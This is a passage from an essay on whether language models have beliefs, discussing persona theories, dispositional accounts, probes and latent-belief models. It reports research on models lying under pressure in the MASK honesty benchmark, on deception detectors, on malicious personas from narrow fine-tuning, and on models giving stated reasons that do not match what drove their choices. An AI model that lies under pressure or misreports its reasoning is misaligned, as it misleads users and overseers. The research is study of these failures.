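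This matters for the benchmark's findings about scale. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have higher accuracy, meaning that their beliefs were true more often (rank correlation 0.873), and lower honesty scores (−0.599). Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often. The results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family show how these trends can be connected. The last column is what remains after subtracting honest answers and lies.

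| Qwen 2.5 model | Accurate beliefs | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% |
| 3B | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% |
| 14B | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% |
| 72B | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% |

The smallest model tells the fewest lies, but it also gives the fewest honest answers. Ren and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the cases in which a model had no belief. The honesty score still fell with scale, though less steeply. The correlation disappeared under a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs. A forum post introducing *The MASK Benchmark* concludes only that honesty doesn't improve with scale. Later models have done much better on Scale Labs' private examples. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3 per cent, compared with 72.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the score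 alone doesn't distinguish greater honesty from greater evasiveness.

Ren and colleagues think the rise in consistency supports treating models' beliefs as something researchers can study. That seems fair, but the rise doesn't support the view that a model's answer is its belief. By their definition, a model that says *p* when asked and then fails a check has stated *p* without believing it.

#### Carrying a belief into another conversation

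MASK measures a model's belief in a neutral conversation and tests whether the model lies under pressure in another. This works only if the model still holds the belief under pressure. Ren and colleagues try to ensure this by leaving out prompts that offer "new evidence". But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that a prompt can change a model's beliefs in less obvious ways. If it does, a statement that contradicts the model's neutral answer might be sincere.

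For 27 per cent of Scale Labs' private examples, the benchmark doesn't elicit the model's belief, because the prompt supplies the facts. Smith and colleagues doubt that models always believe those facts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the role of an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, it described its own posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. It seemed to be writing fiction, in which case the prompt established only what was true in a story. The labels can also be hard to get right. Anthropic, which reused MASK scenarios in its own work on deception, reports that one round of review changed about a quarter of its labels.

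Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set a higher standard, under which a model lies only if it believes the contrary in the same context where it makes the statement. They also point out that showing a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they have some way to detect. Yet when they prompt models to lie about trivia, they use a correct answer to a neutral prompt as evidence of the true belief. They probably had no other evidence to use without looking at the model's reasoning or its internal workings.

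### Asking again afterwards

Researchers can avoid comparing separate conversations by asking a second question in the same one. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with puzzles about which people can contact one another. After a question that required a long chain of contacts, they asked a simpler one about part of the same chain. They treated the answer to the simpler question as the model's belief, on the psychological principle that easy questions are more likely to draw out what people really think. A wrong answer to the hard question combined with a right answer to the easy one counted as a sign of deceptive behaviour. Because a model might have guessed at the hard question, as they acknowledge, they also looked for a systematic bias in its errors.

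In September 2026, Shkolnikov objected that the later answer shows only what the model favours after reading a different and easier question, not what it believed when it gave the first answer. If a pupil gets 17 × 24 wrong and then answers 7 × 4 correctly, we wouldn't conclude that she had known the answer to the first question all along and concealed it. Shkolnikov calls this mistaken inference "deferred commitment", using "commitment" to mean a choice already fixed at the earlier time, rather than being answerable for a claim.

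Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, the answers were spread across the ten options. The text up to that question and the state of the network were identical in every run, so no run could have contained its own secret choice. The models could keep to a choice when the text contained one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and once a sampled choice had entered the text, later answers followed it in about 99 per cent of cases.

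The experiment is decisive about choices that differ from run to run. It is weaker evidence against claims about factual belief, because a belief stored in the weights would be the same in every run. Shkolnikov accepts that models may have internal states that resemble beliefs, but objects to Wu and colleagues inferring an earlier state from a later report.

Shkolnikov doesn't discuss MASK, whose main belief questions aren't follow-ups to the pressured answer. But the objection seems to apply to one of MASK's supporting checks, in which Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, after its pressured answers, whether it had been truthful. Its reports matched their labels in 83.6 per cent of clearly honest or dishonest cases. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a false statement when asked to review it, but weaker evidence that it believed the statement was false while making it.

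### Which rules can a commitment theorist adopt?

Commitment theorists can justify preferring one answer to another if their reason concerns commitment itself. Sincerity is such a reason, and it excludes the flat-earther's answers. The aquarium expert is a harder case because a request to answer as an expert may be a request for the truth. In the invented example, the pooled verdict depends on whether we include the expert condition.

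Another good reason to prefer an answer is that the model settled the question by considering whether *p* is true. Hieronymi, Singh and Moran could all accept this reason, as long as the model's written reasoning really produced the answer. Preferring such answers gives them a commitment on each occasion, 16 to yes and four to no. This can explain why a considered answer should be preferred to a hasty one, but not which of two conflicting considered answers to prefer.

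Brandom doesn't need a rule for choosing one answer, because a speaker who says yes and later no in the same conversation is committed to both. Whether answers from separate conversations should be scored together depends on whether the same speaker gave them. For Levi, answers are only evidence of an undertaking, however many we count.

Pooling answers, taking a majority of conditions, choosing the most confident answer and requiring unanimity are all sensible ways to estimate how a model tends to respond. But anyone who uses them to *define* belief has adopted a dispositional theory, on which believing *p* is a matter of what the model would say across many circumstances. A sincere yes then no longer guarantees belief, since the pooled answer may be no. The theory has one clear advantage in the goldfish example, because it can describe a model that says yes 49 times in 100 as leaning neither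 way, without choosing one answer as the belief.

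## Do different personas and conversations belong to different believers?

If one sister says that goldfish can remember things for months and the other says that they can't, neither has contradicted herself. Defenders of the answer-as-belief view could similarly say that two conflicting answers from a model are a problem for their view only if the same subject gave both. Perhaps a model answering as a ship's surgeon is a different subject from the same model answering as a journalist, or Monday's conversation has a different subject from Tuesday's. We then wouldn't need a rule for choosing between the answers, because each would be the belief of the subject that gave it.

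Whether this works depends on who, or what, gives a chatbot's answers.

### Who might the believer be?

If the believer is the model's weights, different answers can't belong to different believers, because the same weights produce every answer. But few philosophers think the weights are the believer. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) separates the bare model from the dialogue system built around it, and argues that it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. David Chalmers also rejects the weights in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his reasons: a model in this sense is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much across contexts for any one description to fit. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may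 run on servers in New York, then Texas, then California, while each chip handles many conversations at once.

That leaves the *instance*, which is the model's fixed weights together with the text of one conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and lasts from one click to the next even though computers around the world maintain it. But the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting character that users seem to meet is an illusion, because almost nothing except the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree with him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, arguing that such characters could plausibly have minds.

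Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch by describing how the network processes a conversation. It stores intermediate results for every token and uses them when it processes later tokens. By the 101st token, the open model Llama 3 70B is using 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information isn't in the transcript. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and then steered the line towards that ending. If another model took over after Claude had written "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end on "habit" instead.

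For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models mid-conversation brings in a new mind. Chalmers instead proposes that the subject is the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. On his view, the subject survives a change of model.

A third group of candidates divides subjects by persona. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that can be recognised when it returns. Their main example is the helpful assistant that developers train. Another is a malicious character that can appear when researchers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. The model may then give violent or hateful answers on unrelated topics. A persona could be a separate subject within each conversation or a single subject that appears in many.

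The table shows how many believers each candidate implies in three situations.

| Candidate | The assistant answers in two fresh conversations | The persona changes during a conversation | The model changes during a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One | One | Two |
| Instance | Two | One | Two |
| Thread | Two | One | One |
| Persona within an instance | Two | Two | Two |
| Persona across a model's conversations | One | Two | Two |

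The goldfish answers belong in the first column, since the assistant said yes in one conversation and no in another. The trained assistant character is probably what most people have in mind when they ask what Claude or ChatGPT thinks. If that character is one subject across conversations, it gave both answers, so appealing to it doesn't help the defender.

Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar problem. Suppose two users talk to the same persona, and each gives it credible but incompatible news of an event that happened after its training. One mind may then believe both *p* and not-*p*. They reply that such a mind would have many independent branches, and that it is no stranger for branches to differ than for a person to believe different things at different times, because different experiences explain both. That's a fair answer for the two users, but it doesn't apply to the goldfish, because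 neither conversation contained any news about goldfish and the two branches "experienced" only a different wording of the question.

### What the philosophers claim

None of these philosophers says that a model believes whatever it states. Chalmers attributes only *quasi-beliefs* to chatbots. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing *p*, whether or not it has a mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have a quasi-belief about how big the flat is. Chalmers also accepts that models lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where they behave too inconsistently, though he thinks they behave consistently enough to have many others. He could therefore say that the goldfish model has no quasi-belief about goldfish memory, even though it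 answers the question every time.

Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *What does ChatGPT want?*, start from interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman use this theory to decide where one subject ends and another begins. They propose looking for something whose behaviour a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires can predict, without dividing the system too finely. They conclude that instances qualify as subjects but the weights don't. On their view, an instance generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals its prompt gives it.

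Beckmann and Butlin argue that the instance and the two kinds of persona are all serious candidates for the believer, without choosing among them. They also argue that personas would improve Goldstein and Lederman's predictions. Some users report that, over a long conversation, a chatbot turned into a new being with its own feelings and projects. Chalmers calls this being "Aura". Nobody told the model to become Aura, so one could not have predicted it from the assistant's values and the prompt's instructions.

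Their evidence that personas are more than a manner of speaking comes partly from a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average activity inside the network for each role. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in this activity among roles. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles close to the trained assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. During a conversation that brought out the persona Aura, the model Qwen 3 32B moved steadily away from the assistant end.

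Beckmann and Butlin then took such a conversation and changed the stored results for the model's own earlier replies, moving them back towards the assistant without altering the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". This is a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that the network carries a persona forward in its stored results as well as in the transcript. It doesn't settle whether Aura is a new subject or the old one with new ideas about itself. We usually think that Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his skull, was the same man after the accident, even though people said he was "no longer Gage". Like Gage, Aura keeps access to what came before the change.

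### A model that takes itself for Qwen

A prompt might also change what one subject believes without creating a second subject. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake such a change in belief for a lie. They looked for this kind of change in what a model says about its own identity.

Researchers gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's first message) saying that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. When they later told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, it still called itself Qwen. It changed its answer only when they questioned it at length and gave it convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or when they used contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safeguards.

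Gemini readily dropped less plausible roles. When the system prompt came from the MASK benchmark, which includes the guard in the secret facility under the White House, the same request almost always got Gemini to identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues report that, in informal trials, it also dropped the roles of fictional characters and political figures. They asked four Google models which system prompts were likely to appear in real use, and all four rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the MASK ones. A model may therefore take on a belief from a prompt when the prompt is plausible, and only play along when it isn't.

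Developers train Gemini to follow its system prompt throughout a conversation, so it may call itself Qwen simply to follow that prompt's instructions. Smith and colleagues rejected this explanation because, when they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" or "Act like you are Qwen" instead, Gemini went back to its own name as soon as they told it to stop role-playing.

I don't think that comparison rules out instruction-following, because a model that only followed instructions would behave the same way. "You can stop roleplaying now" cancels an instruction to pretend, but "You are Qwen" doesn't ask the model to pretend, so there is nothing to cancel. One of their system prompts specified that, if a user asked about its background, the model would explain that the named developer had trained it. Gemini's response to evidence better supports their view, since evidence should change a belief and wouldn't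 obviously cancel an instruction. But prompts without such evidence worked too.

A more informative test would check what else changes. If Gemini believes that it is Qwen, it should act on that belief even when nobody has asked its name, such as when a user asks for a program that calls "the model I'm talking to now". If it writes code for Google's service, it was probably just reciting the name. Code for Alibaba's service would be more consistent with belief, although a model that was thoroughly playing the role might write the same code.

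Even if Smith and colleagues are right, their result does little to explain why models change their answers. A system prompt is a reasonable source of information about which model is running, as a hospital wristband is for a patient with amnesia, so Gemini would be changing its mind because of testimony. The goldfish model received no testimony, and neither did the models whose answers changed when researchers moved option A. One subject with a false belief about itself would also be enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, so we don't need a second subject.

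### Sincere and performative answers

Some answers change between personas without any change in belief. A *performative* assertion is one that speaker and listener both understand not to be the speaker's own view, such as a line in a play or an essay that argues a side on request. A *sincere* assertion is one the speaker puts forward as true in their own voice. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions and exempts role-play the user has set up.

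This helps answer Congdon's objection to Chalmers. Congdon argues that if one instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, they are only predictions about what fits the context, and it isn't useful to call them a psychological state. But when a user asks for a villain, the villain's lines are performative, and they don't reverse the assistant's beliefs any more than playing Iago reverses an actor's.

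The distinction between sincere and performative speech applies to statements rather than speakers, so a single persona can make both kinds of statement. The assistant speaks performatively when it writes a persuasive essay, and a shop's chatbot with an invented name and a cheerful personality speaks sincerely when it tells a customer that the shop closes at six.

A persona other than the assistant may also mean what it says. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish full personas from *roles*, which are shallower and can be played by an underlying persona. They cite work by Berczi and Kim in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, whereas a model pushed much further into the character did not. They also cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that convincing historical roles left a model's internal representations of truth largely intact, while training that brought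 out the malicious persona changed them more. If those findings hold up, the Voldemort that refused harmful requests is a role the assistant was playing, while the one that did not refuse may be a persona that means what it says.

Developers have good reason to treat the assistant's sincere answers as the ones that matter, since they train and sell the assistant and users rely on it. But a norm describes how a company wants its model to speak, and the model can fall short of it. Using sincerity to identify beliefs also risks circularity, because Green's definition makes sincerity depend on belief. We would have to know what the model believes before we could tell which answers were sincere. Both goldfish answers are sincere in the weaker sense, because the assistant gave each in its own voice in reply to a straightforward question.

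### Changes within one persona

Paraphrase and answer order are therefore the hardest cases for the reply. Phi-3-mini had the same persona after "heat" moved down the list of options, and none of the persona research suggests that replacing "remember" with "stretch" takes a model out of its assistant character. To attribute these answers to different believers, a defender has to argue that separate conversations have different believers even when the persona is the same.

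Suppose someone asks the plain goldfish question in 100 fresh conversations and gets 60 yeses and 40 noes. If each instance is a separate believer, 60 of them believe that goldfish remember for months, 40 believe that they don't, and none is inconsistent. The best forecast for the next conversation is a 60 per cent chance of yes, based on how these weights have answered the question so far. The beliefs of the first 100 instances add nothing to that record, and the 101st instance has not begun, so it has no beliefs to predict from. As with beliefs that last only for the occasion, the defender can call the answers consistent but can no longer use beliefs to predict them.

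But if practically every conversation with a model produces the answer that Paris is the capital of France, we can predict that the next instance will agree, and it seems natural to say that each instance starts out with the belief because they all share the same weights. Once an instance has answered, its answer may also predict its later replies, as it did in Shkolnikov's experiment with secretly chosen options. But a belief that starts with the first answer can't explain that answer, and the answer-as-belief view was supposed to tell us what the model believed when we asked.

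Treating each conversation as a separate believer doesn't explain changes within a single conversation. The models that Sokol and colleagues tested affirmed that the Moon landing happened, then gave way under pressure some turns later. On the instance view, each was one believer that changed its mind for poor reasons. A defender might suggest that the pressure had pushed the model into another persona. Researchers could check this by tracking the model's position between the assistant and the ghosts, but Sokol and colleagues studied only the replies. Otherwise, the defender has to divide the conversation itself among several believers. Congdon proposes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens, each produced by particular weights from the text before it. That would rule out self-contradiction, but no subject would last long enough to finish a sentence.

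Goldstein and Lederman's warning against dividing subjects too finely is meant to exclude cases like this. We can turn the warning into a rough test by asking whether a proposed boundary between subjects predicts anything beyond the answers that prompted it. The malicious persona passes because, once we know that a model has adopted it, we can expect hostile answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests. A boundary between "remember" and "stretch" fails because it predicts nothing beyond the two answers we already had.

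The commitment view makes short-lived believers even harder to accept. When Nadia's friend misses his train, he can go back to her the next day and complain. If she replied that yesterday's speaker was a different Nadia, he would think she was avoiding blame. Someone who complains to a chatbot in a new conversation may be told that a different instance made the claim, and on the instance view that would be true. An instance can defend or withdraw what it said during its own conversation, but afterwards nobody can answer for the claim, except perhaps the company.

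A defender who wants to keep a single believer can say instead that one of the goldfish answers was a slip. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that this distinction applies to models, which can succeed by relying on superficial patterns and can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability researchers are testing. An unusual phrase might trip up a model that has good information about goldfish, just as a badly worded exam question can trip up a student who knows the subject. This can reasonably explain why one believer gives two answers, but it means that the model stated something it didn't believe.

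## Is the belief something that lies behind the answers?

If one of the goldfish answers was a slip, then the model's belief and its answer are different things, and the answer is only evidence of the belief. Changing answers are then much less alarming. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature three times and reads 37.9, 38.4 and 38.1 degrees concludes that the readings are imprecise, not that the patient has three temperatures or none. But the comparison works only if a model has something that its answers are evidence of, as the readings are evidence of the patient's temperature. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for it in the overall pattern of what a model says and does, and in the activity inside its network.

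### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), Schwitzgebel compares a belief to a personality trait. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so when asked, to look there when she wants one, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to feel surprised if the shelf is empty, and to conclude that the fridge isn't empty. The list is endless, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. On this account, if she has most of them, including the central ones, she has the belief, and there is no further fact about what she really thinks. A missing disposition doesn't always count against the belief. A stingy host who denies having any beer still believes it is there, because his wish to keep it excuses the denial.

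Some people fit only part of the pattern. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend and defends him when her husband raises the subject, yet she is suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing and not believing that he smokes, so it would be wrong to say either, however much we learned about her. She feels quite confident in some situations and equally confident of the opposite in others, which is different from being 60 per cent sure. The goldfish model that nearly always says yes to one wording and no to the other resembles her, while a model that says yes about half the time under every wording is more like someone who is unsure.

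Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, defends this verdict against its rivals. His main example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. She is nevertheless surprised when black students make good comments, and her bias affects her grading. Saying that she believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not is confusing until we add in which respects she acts on each claim, and once we have added that, saying she believes both tells us nothing more. Saying that she switches between the two beliefs leaves it unclear what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. It is similarly unclear what a model believes about goldfish between conversations.

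Schwitzgebel prefers to describe Juliet as he would describe his computer, which is stable except just after a print job. He can fairly call the computer stable when his son wants to play games on it, and unstable when a friend wants to print her dissertation.

How far someone departs from the pattern also matters. Schwitzgebel accepts that a man trembling on a high glass floor still believes that it will hold him, because his fear affects only a narrow range of what he does, whereas Juliet's bias shows up in many of her judgements. By that standard, a model can still have a belief if one odd phrase changes its answer, but not if its answers change across many wordings and tasks. However, Schwitzgebel admits that if most people were like Geraldine on most subjects, these patterns would have little purpose. Calling a model "in between" about goldfish is therefore informative only if the model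 fits the pattern on plenty of other subjects.

He applies the theory to AI in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Because his pattern includes conscious experiences such as surprise, a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between believer. To set that problem aside, he defines *belief\**, with an asterisk, which leaves experience out. A model believes\* that *p* if it

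- consistently outputs *p*, or something equivalent, when asked directly
- frequently outputs *p* when it is relevant to something else
- rarely denies *p* or claims not to know
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from *p* when they matter to what it is writing
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against *p*.

The answer-as-belief view keeps only the first of these conditions, without the word "consistently".

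In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models did not generally meet his five conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 gave different answers about whether waffles are better than eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, answered iron and then concluded a few lines later that it was cobalt. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Both models are now old, and models now answer a good deal more questions consistently, so his verdict is weak evidence about current ones. His conditions are still a useful checklist because four of the five concern more than the reply to a direct question.

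### Four conditions on what happens inside

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a model. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. However, researchers can read and alter every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that marks a claim as true or false and that the model uses to work out its output. They propose four conditions for such a representation, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

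| Condition | What the representation must do | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly mark truths as true, on subjects where the model should know | On most test questions, what is true is also what is widely accepted |
| Coherence | Respect logic and probability, and treat sentences with the same meaning alike | Other properties, such as "believed by most Westerners", can pass too |
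| Uniformity | Work the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects | A model might track truth piecemeal |
| Use | Help to determine what the model outputs | Nobody understands the whole process well enough to test this fully |

An earlier failure shows why accuracy isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). It sorted true statements from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, which showed that the probe had picked up something other than truth.

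Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the representation was probably functioning as a belief.

The objection from changing answers bears most directly on coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein want "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" to yield the same measured belief. This condition applies to the model's representation, not to the answer it gives. A model could represent the goldfish claim as true under both wordings and still say no to one of them if something else, such as a preference for the first option, affected the reply. So whether anything behind the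 answers is steadier than the answers themselves is an empirical question.

Herrmann and Levinstein are more cautious about stability over time. They think it may be reasonable to expect some of a model's beliefs to persist when it gets new information within a conversation. But they leave open whether to require this, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires people's beliefs to fit together from one day to the next.

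### One number behind sixteen answers

The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder looked for a steadier quantity without examining the network's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they ask whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's responses to a case, predicts its other responses to the same case. They interpret that number as a degree of belief, which is *latent* because nobody observes it directly.

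They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

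For every case they collected 16 outputs. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to recommend screening. One was a plain decision, and the other 12 presented four levels of risk in three ways each. For instance, they might tell the model to screen anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of the disease, tell it that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer it a bet that wins four points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. In all three versions, someone who wants the best average outcome should screen the patient or take the bet when the probability is above 20 per cent.

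For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here *z* is the latent belief about the case, a number between 0 and 1, and $a_j = 1$ means that the model takes the action in decision *j*. $\alpha_j$ reflects how readily the model acts in decision *j*, and $\beta_j$, which must be positive, reflects how sharply that decision depends on *z*. Only *z* differs from patient to patient. When the model states a probability, that number is assumed to be scattered around *z*, which sets the scale of *z*.

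Suppose a model is equally likely to screen or not when *z* is 0.2. If $\beta_j$ is 3, it will screen 8 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1 and 95 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.4. If $\beta_j$ is 0.5, those figures are 40 and 62 per cent, so the decision depends only weakly on the belief. The formula is deliberately rigid, because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough.

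Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgements and predicted all 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the judgements. They measured success by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Of the nine models, the highly capable ones scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their outputs. Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, did much worse.

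Two further checks strengthen the result. Allowing two latent numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, brought no detectable improvement. For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate when tested on a way of presenting the decision, or a whole domain, that the researchers had left out of the fitting. If there were no fact about what these models believed about a patient, one number should not account for so many of their responses.

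#### What the answers add up to

The stated probability is a good measurement of *z* in strong models. In the best of them, it recovers over 90 per cent of the above-chance concordance that all the responses give together. If all the responses gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86, since chance is 0.50. This helps anyone who wants to know what a model believes and can ask only once, but it treats the answer as a measurement of something behind it, and in weaker models that measurement is poor.

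The method also explains some apparent contradictions. Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance, then turns down a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above a third, so the two responses seem to reflect different beliefs. But the model may be using one belief with a different threshold for bets. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher *z* to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. The strongest model they examined, GPT-5.6 Terra, was largely free of such framing effects, and its thresholds were also the closest to the ones in its instructions.

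They then asked whether *z* belongs to the model's weights or to an instance, which matters to anyone who treats separate conversations as separate believers. For 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five different passages of reasoning about the same case, then sampled five probability reports after each passage. About half of the variance in the reports on a given case came from which passage the model had written. Reports made after the same passage usually predicted a decision better than reports made after a different one, though evidence from a different passage generally kept some predictive value. Both levels therefore matter, since instances of one model tend to start from similar beliefs and reasoning moves them apart. One half is a share of the variance, so it doesn't measure how far apart they moved, and the test didn't include either GPT-5.6 model.

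#### How far the result reaches

The study covers one-off questions with two possible outcomes, and it varies the question much more than it varies irrelevant details. The patient description stays the same word for word, and the kidney prompts always list the action first. A steady preference for option A would change $\alpha_j$ without making the decisions any harder to predict, so the design can't detect the bias that Phi-3-mini showed when "heat" moved down the list. Every prompt also asks the model to reason before answering. The results therefore provide little evidence about quick answers, personas or a user who keeps arguing.

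*z* could also simply reflect how many worrying words a profile contains. If a model leaned more towards "yes" as that count rose, a single number could still account for its answers. This explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Terra, because a count of worrying words would have to behave like a probability to match thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33 per cent. For weaker models it remains possible, and Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have ruled it out. They say that they assess belief in purely predictive terms, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief.

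### Do models act on what they say?

Smolin and Wilder cite earlier criticisms that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability (Chen and colleagues, 2026) and that what models state doesn't match what they do (Pal and colleagues, 2025). They reply that people are also bad at converting vague beliefs into numbers. That seems right. A model could rank patients by risk very consistently and still give figures for "has the disease" and "doesn't have the disease" that add up to 110 per cent. But "degree of belief" would then mean only a consistent ranking, which is less than most theories of rational belief require.

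*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, contains a stricter test. If a model bases its decision on its belief, then once we know the belief, knowing the decision should not help us predict the truth any better. Suppose a model gives a group of patients the same 10 per cent chance of disease, but the ones it sends for screening are ill twice as often as the others. Its decisions must then draw on information that its reported belief leaves out. When Smolin and Wilder applied the test to *z*, they found only small violations in highly capable models, below 5 per cent in relative terms. But they had inferred *z* from all 16 responses, so this result doesn't show that the stated number alone would pass the test.

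Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' choices with the reasons the models gave. Each model chose between two options, such as two drugs, rated low, medium or high on four attributes (efficacy, adherence, safety and durability). Neither option was better on everything. The model also named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a formula much like Smolin and Wilder's, which gives each attribute a weight and adds up the weighted differences between the options. They tested four fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini, with and without extended reasoning.

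The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. But the model's stated reason matched the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice in only 61.0 per cent of cases. Some of these mismatches are harmless, since it is hard to say which of two nearly equal reasons mattered more. The mismatch rate was 42.0 per cent where the attributes' contributions were closest and 11.0 per cent where the difference was clearest.

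When the formula identified a different attribute from the one the model named, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description and asked again. Across 314 mismatches, removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the model's. So in these cases the pattern of past choices was a better guide to the model's decision than its own explanation.

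This counts against treating statements as the whole of belief, though less than it first seems. A model that misreports *why* it chose a drug may still believe everything it says about the drug's safety. Freedman and Toni speak only of a weak, local form of "superficial belief". The choices also weren't especially steady. Over different layouts and repeated samples of the same problem, two choices agreed 73.3 per cent of the time, and two stated reasons agreed 62.4 per cent of the time.

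### Can probes find the belief?

If answers and choices are both noisy, one could try to read the belief directly from the network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified clear truths and falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, fairly early in its processing. It concludes that not every wrong answer is due to a model's inability to tell what is true.

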